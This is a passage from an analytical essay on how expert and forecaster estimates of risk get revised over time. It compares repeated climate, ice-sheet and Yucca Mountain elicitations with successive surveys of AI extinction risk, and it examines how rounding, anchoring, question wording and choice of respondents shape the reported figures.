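Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 4% and treats a factor of two in either direction as one standard deviation. A revision of three standard deviations would then change the estimate by a factor of eight, to 32% or 0.5%. If revisions follow a normal distribution on this scale, one at least this large has a 1 in 370 chance. If the forecaster misjudges uncertainty as badly as the population and energy forecasters did, the chance is about one in three. A rational forecaster can give at most a 12.5% chance to the estimate ever rising eightfold, so either most of these large revisions would be falls or many of the first estimates were badly reasoned. This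 example shows only the possible scale of revisions, because Shlyakhter studied errors in measured quantities, not revisions of probabilities.

The figures for projections also depend on how the forecasters' ranges are interpreted. The forecasters published low, middle and high values without saying how likely the true value was to fall between the low and the high. Shlyakhter assumed a 68% chance, but some forecasters may have meant the values only as illustrative scenarios. On the other hand, Shlyakhter left out the most extreme errors, including about a quarter of the energy projections, which missed by more than 100 standard deviations.

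In these cases, experts remained overconfident even after more research. Successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime came closer to the modern value, but physicists also narrowed their stated uncertainty, so the errors stayed about as large in standard deviations. Energy projections made three years ahead were somewhat more accurate than those made seven years ahead, but their ranges were also narrower, and outcomes fell far outside them about as often. Shlyakhter suggests that forecasters widen their ranges by a safety factor based on past errors in the same field.

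### Panels that answered the same question twice

All of this evidence comes from comparing estimates with the true answers. For most catastrophic risks the true answer is unknown, but researchers can still ask a second panel the same question and see whether it gives a different estimate.

#### Climate sensitivity

In 1995 Granger Morgan and David Keith published interviews with 16 American climate scientists about climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Most gave best estimates between about 2°C and 4°C, but one expected only about 0.3°C. In 2010 Kirsten Zickfeld, Morgan, Keith and a colleague published interviews with 14 leading scientists. Ten gave more than a 17% chance to a sensitivity above 4.5°C, and all 14 named clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future warming.

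These two results do not give a revision factor, because one concerns best estimates and the other concerns the chance of an extreme value. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has published comparable figures. Its best estimate was 2.5°C in 1995 and about 3°C in 2007, a revision factor of 1.2. Estimates of the chance of an extreme value have been less stable. In 2021 the IPCC combined evidence from clouds, past temperatures and ancient climates. Its best estimate was still 3°C, and it put the chance of more than 4°C at about 17% and of more than 5°C at about 5%. The chance of more than 4.5°C must therefore be between about 5% and 17%, lower than most of the 2010 panel had thought.

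Morgan and Keith also asked their experts how a large 15-year research programme would affect their uncertainty. Every expert thought it might grow by more than a quarter, and one put the chance of that at about 40%. This is consistent with rational updating, which requires only that people expect their uncertainty to fall on average.

#### Ice sheets and sea level

Expert uncertainty about the ice sheets grew between two elicitations. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall (2013) used Cooke's model to estimate how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100, and Bamber and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists 10 experts for the first panel and 20 for the second.

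The first panel's combined median was 29 cm, with a 95th percentile of 84 cm. The second panel gave separate estimates for two levels of warming. Its median was 26 cm for 2°C and 51 cm for 5°C, with 95th percentiles of 81 cm and 178 cm. The first panel had not used these scenarios, so the revision factor for the median could be from 0.9 to 1.8, depending on which scenario better matches the first panel's estimate. Bamber and colleagues concluded that experts had become less certain since the IPCC's 2013 report, mainly because of doubts about how quickly the ice might flow into the sea.

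#### Volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain

The third case concerns a very small probability. The US Department of Energy planned to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which has small, long-extinct volcanoes nearby. In 1996 a panel of ten experts estimated the chance per year that rising magma would cut through the repository. Their average was 1.5 in 100 million, with a 90% range from 0.05 to 4.9 in 100 million. In 2008 a panel of eight, most of whom had served on the first, averaged 3.1 in 100 million.

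The department convened the second panel because magnetic surveys suggested that more old volcanoes might lie buried in the area, and it had since drilled into some of the suspected sites. The estimate doubled, partly because the planned layout of the repository had changed. The first panel's models gave 1.7 in 100 million for the new layout, so the estimate rose by a factor of about 1.8 when both panels are compared on the same layout.

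| Estimate | First panel | Second panel | Revision factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level rise from ice sheets by 2100, median | 29 cm | 26 cm (2°C) or 51 cm (5°C) | 0.9 or 1.8 |
| Same, 95th percentile | 84 cm | 81 cm (2°C) or 178 cm (5°C) | 1.0 or 2.1 |
| Magma reaching the Yucca Mountain repository, per year | 1.7 in 100 million | 3.1 in 100 million | 1.8 |

The combined estimates changed by a factor of about two or less over six to twelve years, much less than the tenfold revisions from reanalysing some natural hazard records.

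The Yucca Mountain revision was also small compared with the first panel's stated range, which spanned a factor of about 90. But there are only three cases, and the panels were not independent, because some people took part twice and the second panels knew the first panels' results. The agreement also doesn't show that the estimates were right, as Birge's value for the speed of light illustrates.

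### Long-range political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of experts on questions about society. From the 1980s to the early 2000s, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming recent trends would continue. About 15% of the outcomes they called impossible happened.

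Tetlock found that experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds were more accurate than those who explained most things with one big theory. The least accurate forecasts were long-range ones that the single-theory experts made in their own field, where they knew enough to argue persuasively for almost any prediction.

Tetlock and colleagues later scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. The questions were about things that change slowly, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also declined faster with time.

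Forecasters do much better on questions that resolve soon. In a later three-year tournament on world events, thousands of participants were overconfident by only about three percentage points. They could see their results and learn from them, which is not yet possible with forecasts for 2100.

### What this supports about rare events

Almost all of these tests concern quantities that someone later measured or events that were reasonably likely. They give good reason to think that experts' ranges for a rare catastrophe are too narrow, but they don't show whether the central estimate is too high or too low. Tetlock's experts underestimated the probability of outcomes they dismissed, which suggests that very small estimates should be higher. Friedman's officials too often judged false statements to be true, which suggests that estimates should be lower. Tetlock's result may also exaggerate how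 often supposedly impossible events happen, because researchers tend to ask about outcomes that at least some people take seriously.

A single outcome does little to settle a disagreement between experts. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses an October 2005 survey in which experts estimated the chance that the H5N1 bird flu virus would start spreading efficiently between people within three years. The median was about 15% among medical experts and about 60% among experts from other fields. The virus did not start spreading this way, but that doesn't refute either estimate. Someone who had trusted both equally should afterwards favour the lower one by only about two to one (0.85/0.40 ≈ 2.1).

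Evidence builds up even more slowly for rarer events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 5% chance. Each disaster that doesn't happen favours the first forecaster by a ratio of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so it would take 56 in a row to favour that forecaster by ten to one.

Seed questions cannot fully replace this missing record. An analyst could score AI experts on questions about next year's AI systems, but skill at those may not carry over to judging the chance of extinction. Colson and Cooke also warn that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour, as it does in AI development. When no relevant seed questions exist, Cooke and Goossens advise a more modest aim, such as a census of the range of opinion in a field. The surveys of AI researchers are such censuses, so repeating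 them can show whether opinion has changed but not whether it has become more accurate.

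## What repeated surveys of AI risk show

Researchers have rarely asked comparable groups the same question about catastrophic AI risk more than once. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, whose surveys of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the last two surveys, the date by which researchers thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier. The other repeated studies either followed people for only a few months or asked about the size of AI's impact rather than its danger.

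### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical from one survey to the next. For one question, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

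The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% all three times. However, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* mentions a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues that offered the same range of outcomes. Its 524 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2022, and the median was 2%. With this survey included, the medians in chronological order are 5%, 2%, 5% and 5%. The dip is only weak evidence that researchers became less worried and then more worried again, because other questions in Zhang's survey may have influenced the answers. But it suggests that a similar survey of similar people could easily produce a figure other than 5%.

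The median is also a coarse measure because many people answer in round numbers. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%, so a fifth gave at least 5% but less than 10%. The median stays in that range unless the first share falls below half or the second rises to half. In 2022, the second share was almost half, at 48%. If about a dozen more of the 559 respondents had said 10%, the 2022 median would have been 10%, and the 2023 result would have looked like a halving of the estimated risk.

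The rest of the distribution did change between 2022 and 2023. The share of people giving at least 10% fell by ten percentage points. That is more than four times the standard error of about 2.3 points, so chance differences in who was sampled are unlikely to explain the drop. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, a revision factor of 0.64.

Part of this fall may come from who finished the survey. In 2022 only 76% of those who began it answered this question, compared with 97% in 2023. If the people who gave up in 2022 were less worried than those who continued, the 2022 mean was too high. But the same effect should also have inflated the 2022 answers about human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and there the mean barely changed. Although the 2022 sample for that question was small, the observed change is nearly three standard errors away from a five-point fall. Researchers gave lower numbers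 on one question about the worst outcomes but not on another, so it is hard to say that they had become less worried.

The median probability researchers gave the worst outcome stayed the same, but their opinions changed more clearly on other subjects. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. The share of researchers who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

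The median researcher in all three surveys also gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 10% chance that machines vastly better than humans at every profession would exist within those two years. These constant medians fit two explanations equally well: researchers' views on these subjects may be settled, or people who have seldom thought about a remote possibility may pick the same few round numbers whenever someone asks.

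AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its FAQ still lists the results as "coming soon". The published results therefore end in October 2023 and don't show how researchers reacted to the much more capable systems of the next three years.

### Why the date could move without the risk

The table gives the years by which researchers as a group thought two milestones would be feasible. Full automation of labour means machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

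| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving changed by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months before the 2023 survey. Those months included the launch of ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI safety. The date for full automation became 26 years later, then 48 years earlier, so researchers' long-range forecasts can change substantially in either direction.

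These dates depend partly on how the analysts processed the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps require judgement. But the shift also appears in the raw answers. Half of the respondents directly estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. With the most extreme answers removed, their average estimate was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a 95% range of 7.6 to 17.4 years.

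Recruiting from more venues in 2023 does not explain the shift either, because respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave a date within about three months of the others'. Forecasts of nearer and more specific achievements changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, researchers expected 21 sooner and 11 later, and the average shift was one year.

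The risk estimate could stay at 5% while the forecast arrival date moved 13 years earlier because the question about extremely bad outcomes has no date. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and estimate how badly it will turn out, whenever it arrives. They can therefore expect it sooner without thinking it will be more dangerous.

The risk in the near future does rise, however. In 2022, a researcher who held the group's figures would have given even odds that the machines would arrive by 2060, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome whenever they arrived. That implies a 2.5% chance that they would arrive by 2060 and turn out extremely badly. In 2023, the group's figures implied the same 2.5% chance for arrival by 2047. Spread evenly over the years up to those dates, the risk rose from 0.066% to 0.104% for each year of possible arrival, a revision factor of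 about 1.6. A question with a fixed date might have picked up some of this change, but AI Impacts first set a time limit in 2023, when it asked some respondents about the next 100 years.

One could also argue that the undated estimate should have gone up, because an earlier arrival leaves less time to make the technology safe. Experts on the LEAP panel gave a much higher risk for rapid progress than for slow progress. AI researchers in 2023 may not have shared this view, or they may have thought that the new public attention to safety made up for the lost time. A repeated cross-section cannot show whether the people who shortened their timelines also changed their risk estimates.

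### Four months of argument in 2022

The AI Impacts respondents answered alone in about 15 minutes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, tested what happens when people argue about their estimates for months. Participants first made forecasts on their own. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's forecasts and reasoning before making their final forecasts.

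The organisers wanted to reward accuracy but could not wait until 2100 to check the forecasts. For the long-range questions, they paid participants for predicting other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for written reasons that helped others forecast well. Reciprocal scoring encourages people to take the task seriously, and some evidence suggests that those who do well at it are also better at short-range forecasting. But it rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, so a participant could do well by predicting a mistake that others shared.

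The table shows median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The ranges are 95% bootstrap intervals, calculated from the medians of many random samples of the answers.

| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.0–4.0% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

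The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', but its interval spans a factor of 20. If the organisers repeated the exercise with a new group of AI experts of the same size, the median could be 1% or 8% even if opinion in the field had not changed. The superforecasters' median was uncertain too. In a separate survey of the tournament's superforecasters, the median for the same risk was 0.225%. That is a revision factor of 0.6, well within the interval in the table.

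Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Some of this may be due to the format. In comments on the announcement, one reader gives dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters, so many experts were not there to persuade others or be persuaded. One participant doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects and wished for calls. Another often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten most of the question by then. Participants also had 59 questions to discuss, which left little time for each.

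The 2023 collaboration between worried experts and sceptics avoided several of these obstacles because it was small, covered one subject and included video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the typical member of the worried group spent 31. But the two groups' median estimates ended almost as far apart as they started. Poor discussion therefore cannot be the main reason estimates stayed where they were.

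In the tournament, participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Their estimates for AI may partly reflect a general sense of how fragile civilisation is, which an argument about machine learning would do little to change.

Experts and superforecasters held to incompatible estimates through the same months of criticism, so the persistence of an estimate does not show that it is well-founded. If each group had trusted the other's judgement as much as its own, sharing their reasons should have brought their estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so their results so far offer little basis for preferring one group.

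Participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tournament therefore shows how estimates respond to arguments, but not how the same people responded to the rapid progress that followed.

### The same people nine months apart

LEAP provides the best evidence of how individual experts change their minds as AI advances. Panelists forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040 in the first wave, in the summer of 2025. They answered again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. They used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

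Panelists gave a probability for each level, and the researchers averaged the levels using those probabilities as weights. For example, someone who gave 50% to Level 7 and 50% to Level 8 would have an expected level of 7.5. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two waves for 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both, and for members of the public.

| Group | Expected level, 2025 | Expected level, 2026 | Change |
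|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The averages rose only slightly, but many participants changed their forecasts much more, and most of these large changes cancelled out in the average. Of the 264 participants, 74% stayed within one level (the distance between electricity and agriculture) of their earlier forecast. About 40 (15%) moved up by more than one level, and about 29 (11%) moved down by more than one level.

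The superforecasters also moved closer to the experts, narrowing the gap from 0.36 to 0.17 levels in nine months without any organised attempt at persuasion. In the tournament, the two groups had argued about the risk of extinction without converging. Watching the technology develop may settle disagreements better than debating it, although how much AI will matter is easier to observe than how likely it is to kill everyone.

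These figures measure the size of AI's impact, not its risk. A technology could reach Level 10 by ending all disease or by ending humanity. In the 2026 wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and many of them must have expected that effect to be very large.

The rise in expected impact could also correspond to a large increase in risk or to none. Suppose an expert thinks that AI can cause a catastrophe only if it reaches Level 9 or 10, and that the danger at those levels is always the same. In 2026 experts on average gave those two levels a combined 35% chance. An increase of 0.20 in the expected level could mean that 20 percentage points of probability had moved from Level 8 to Level 9. The chance of reaching Level 9 or 10 would then have risen from 15% to 35%, more than doubling the expert's estimate of the risk. If the same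 20 points had moved from Level 6 to Level 7, the estimate would not have changed. The share of experts who thought Level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%, which suggests that much of the movement was into Level 8 rather than beyond it.

LEAP's first published results on an AI catastrophe came from its ninth wave, in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute said the next wave would be about AI's benefits, and it does not appear to have published a repeat of the catastrophe question. Until it does, LEAP's results cannot show how stable the panel members' estimates of catastrophic risk are.

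### Surveys of people who work on AI safety

People who work on reducing the dangers of AI have also surveyed one another. *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021) reports on two questions about the chance that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been. The median estimate was 20% that this would happen because of too little technical research on AI safety, and 30% that it would happen because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

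In another survey, in February 2026, 59 people in the field were asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean was 34.1%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

The surveys do not show that opinion in this community held steady for five years, even though the 2026 median of 25% falls exactly between the two 2021 figures, because they asked about different things. A future can be drastically worse than it might have been even if humanity survives and stays in charge, for example if people never achieve most of the good that AI makes possible. The 2021 questions named particular causes and had no end date, while the 2026 question covered only the period to 2100 and did not mention AI, although respondents to a survey on AI safety presumably had it in mind. Some 2026 respondents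 objected that permanent disempowerment need not be a disaster if AI systems preserve human values, so people were estimating different outcomes even within that survey.

The respondents probably differed too. The 2026 group chose to take part, and with only 59 people, a slightly different set of respondents could easily have shifted the median by several points. Safety researchers might have become much more or much less worried since 2021, and the two surveys could still have produced these medians.

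### Which estimates can be compared

The table below groups the estimates by the outcome respondents were asked about, so figures in the same group are the most nearly comparable over time. Each sample size is the number of people who answered that question.

| Outcome | Date | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2016 | AI researchers | 5% | – |
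| Same | 2019 | AI researchers (Zhang and colleagues) | 2% | – |
| Same | June–August 2022 | 559 AI researchers | 5% | 14% |
| Same | October 2023 | 2,704 AI researchers | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from AI | June–August 2022 | 149 AI researchers | 5% | 15.7% |
| Same | October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% |
| Same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | June–August 2022 | 162 AI researchers | 10% | – |
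| Same | October 2023 | 661 AI researchers | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI in the next 100 years | October 2023 | 655 AI researchers | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | June–October 2022 | Tournament AI experts | 3% | – |
| Same | June–October 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% | – |
| Future drastically worse, from too little safety research | 2021 | AI safety community | 20% | – |
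| Future drastically worse, from AI not doing what its deployers intended | 2021 | AI safety community | 30% | – |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | February 2026 | 59 people in AI safety | 25% | 34.1% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | – |

Only the AI Impacts questions allow a close comparison over time, because the wording stayed the same and the respondents came from similar populations. The best comparison is between the 2022 and 2023 estimates for an extremely bad outcome, since both samples were large. The median had a revision factor of 1 and the mean 0.64. The medians also had a revision factor of 1 for the two versions of the extinction question that appeared in both years. These comparisons cover only 14 months, and the 2022 samples for the extinction questions were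 so small that a moderate change could have gone undetected.

The 2019 figure belongs in the same group because it comes from a survey that covered the same outcomes and conferences, but a different team collected it, so any change could reflect either a shift in opinion or a difference between the surveys. The 2016 figure is easier to compare with the later ones, but opinion could have fallen and recovered unnoticed during the six-year gap.

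Other pairs in the table are useful for comparing groups of people, but not for measuring change. The closest pair is the AI researchers' estimate for the next 100 years and the safety community's estimate for the years before 2100, which cover nearly the same harm and heavily overlapping periods. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for the researchers. The safety community's median was five times as high and its mean 2.4 times as high. The surveys were more than two years apart, so part of the difference could be a change over time. But the safety community's medians were already 20% and 30% in 2021, although on broader questions, so most of the difference probably comes from who answered.

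A journalist who reported the researchers' 5% in 2023 and the safety community's 25% in 2026 as successive expert estimates would therefore describe a fivefold increase that may never have happened. The same mistake can make the risk appear to fall. The tournament's 0.38% from October 2022 is more than 90% lower than the researchers' 5% from that summer, but it came from superforecasters rather than AI researchers, and the tournament's question left out disempowerment and stopped at 2100.

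The tournament and LEAP can also be compared, because both defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In 2022 the tournament's experts gave a median of 20% for such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. In 2026 LEAP's experts gave 15% if AI progressed rapidly. Rapid progress is the more dangerous of LEAP's scenarios, so the later estimate might have been higher if experts in general had become more alarmed. But the tournament's experts included specialists in nuclear weapons and disease, who may see more danger from those sources than LEAP's AI experts and economists do. That difference could explain the entire drop.

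## How wording, anchoring and choice of respondents affect the figures

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk depend heavily on how people round, which numbers they have already seen, how the question is worded and who agrees to answer it. An estimate can therefore jump when nobody has learned anything new about AI, or stay at 5% while the beliefs behind it change.

### Rounding to 5% and 10%

Suppose a researcher answers surveys using only 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, whichever is closest to what they believe. If their belief rises from 3.6% to 7.4%, they answer 5% both times, so the survey records no change even though their belief has more than doubled. If it then rises to 7.6%, they answer 10%, and the survey records a doubling.

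In a large group, people cross these thresholds at different times, so the mean rises fairly smoothly while the median stays on one round number.

Some critics suspect that "5%" often stands for something far smaller, because people with little practice in probabilities think in whole numbers from 0 to 100. AI Impacts replies that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that if 5% meant less than 1%, it would be hard to say what the many answers of 10% and 50% meant. This is a good defence of the median, but it doesn't cover the answers of 0% and 1%, which may hide very large differences. Someone whose estimate fell from 1% to 0.51% would still answer 1%, but at 0.49% they might answer 0%.

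### Percentages and odds

The format of the answer can matter even more than rounding. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), an online critique, cites an experiment that the institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. Members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some unlikely events, such as a lightning strike. Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller.

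The experiment changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the format or the examples caused the difference. Both formats have known faults. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that percentages work poorly for chances below 1% because they need decimals. But "1 in X" can mislead, since some readers think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500.

AI Impacts points out that only one study has found an effect this large. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents. Their estimates should have been lower if thinking about rare events led people to give tiny numbers.

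### Anchoring on earlier estimates

Anchoring happens when people shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. The background reading for the 2022 tournament listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. After four months, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 4.75% among general existential risk experts and 3% among AI experts. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, suspected that others had treated 10% as the highest figure they could respectably give.

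The superforecasters had the same reading list but finished at 0.38%, so the list did not determine the answers. It may still have moved everyone's estimates some way towards 5%. Giving a random half of the participants a different list could test this.

Anchoring could also make opinion look more stable across a series of surveys than it is. The 5% figure made headlines in January 2024, so many researchers who answer a later survey will have seen it. The AI Impacts invitation also links to earlier surveys, although the linked documents contain little about extinction. Earlier results in the series could not have influenced the first 5% figure, in 2016, but they could partly explain the later ones.

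### Different wordings, similar medians

In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth, which is strong evidence that its figure does not depend on a particular phrasing. The median was also 5% among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so a worried minority did not produce the result.

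Some of these wordings produced inconsistent answers. One question asked about AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment. Another asked about the same outcome arising specifically from human inability to control AI. That is only one of the ways AI could cause it, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. But the second question's median was 10% rather than 5%, and its mean was 19.4% rather than 16.2%. The gap between the means is nearly three standard errors, too large to put down to chance. The researchers had assigned people to the questions at random, so a few words of difference doubled the median within a single month. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

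A third version of the question added "within the next 100 years", and its median was the same as without a time limit. Perhaps researchers think that nearly all the danger falls within those 100 years. Or perhaps they give about 5% to anything that sounds both terrible and remote, in which case the matching medians are a sign of a stock answer. All the versions asked for percentages, so their agreement doesn't show whether asking for odds would change the answers.

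### Who answers

The choice of respondents matters because people within each group disagree widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of AI researchers' answers to the 2023 extinction question ran from 0% to 70%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If two journalists each interviewed ten of these researchers, chosen at random, one could easily report an average of 9% and the other 23%.

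The tournament's forecasters were even further apart in relative terms. Excluding answers of zero, the superforecasters' highest estimate of the risk of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100, but 36 times for 2050 and 200 times for 2030. Changing the mix of experts and superforecasters would therefore change a combined estimate for 2030 by a far larger factor than one for 2100.

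Real samples are seldom random. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement see AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity, so some of the gap between the two groups' estimates may be due to this difference in background rather than to expertise.

The sample also depends on who declines to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and refused to take part because he thought many of them took a doomer's perspective. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation, as she does most requests from strangers, and guessed that the respondents would be more junior as a result.

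In response to the concern that its respondents were self-selected, AI Impacts says that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit after seeing the questions. But only 15% of those invited took part. On the question about an extremely bad outcome, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. The median for everyone invited would be below 5% if the share among nonrespondents were under about 48.6%, a gap of roughly ten points, since 0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 48.6% ≈ 50%.

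Nobody knows how large the gap is, and the known differences bias the figures in opposite directions. Women took part less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes, while people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often but gave higher estimates of the risk. A constant bias affects comparisons over time less. If the same kinds of people decline every survey, each figure may be wrong by a similar amount, and the change between them may still be about right.

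### What researchers worry about most

A survey can also ask about AI risk without asking for a probability. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers who took their University College London (UCL) survey in June and July 2024. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 replies by hand, assigning each to up to three categories.

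| Main worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

This 3.4% and the 5% from AI Impacts measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that researchers had become less worried. The 5% is the probability that the median researcher gave to an event, while the 3.4% is the share of people who named existential risk as their top worry. If every researcher gave extinction a 5% chance but was nearly certain that AI would spread misinformation, they might all name misinformation, and the share naming existential risk would be zero.

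The open question measures what comes to mind first, so a wave of news about deepfakes could change the answers without altering anyone's estimate of extinction risk. The results also depend on how the coders define their categories. Karanam, the survey's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI.

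The UCL result counts against the idea that most researchers expect a catastrophe, since people who did would probably say so. The AI Impacts survey did not find that most do, either. About one in twenty of its respondents gave a probability of 70% or more, which is close to the share of UCL researchers who named existential risk. The two surveys are compatible, although O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all.

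### A vote share reported as a probability

In November 2025, LEAP's first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened, rather than how likely each one was.

*A major flaw* uses an election to explain the difference. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote could have a 70% or 90% chance of winning. Likewise, people with very different beliefs can all forecast that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid".

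| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Chance of rapid progress implied by a 23% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

The table assumes that each panelist reports the average share they expect. Some probably misread the question and gave their own probability instead, as at least one participant later admitted.

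The researchers asked the question in a roundabout way so that they could reward accurate forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panelists' votes. In December 2025 the researchers corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The critique also objects that even the "slow" scenario described considerable progress, which could have raised people's expectations. One of the report's authors replied that some participants thought AI had already reached that level of progress.

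This mistake could also affect estimates of catastrophe. LEAP's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If those are the only two possibilities, the overall risk is 3.8% when rapid progress has a 23% chance and 2.3% when it has a 4% chance. A reader who corrected the misreading could therefore cut their estimate by more than a third without learning anything about AI.

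### One evening at Harvard

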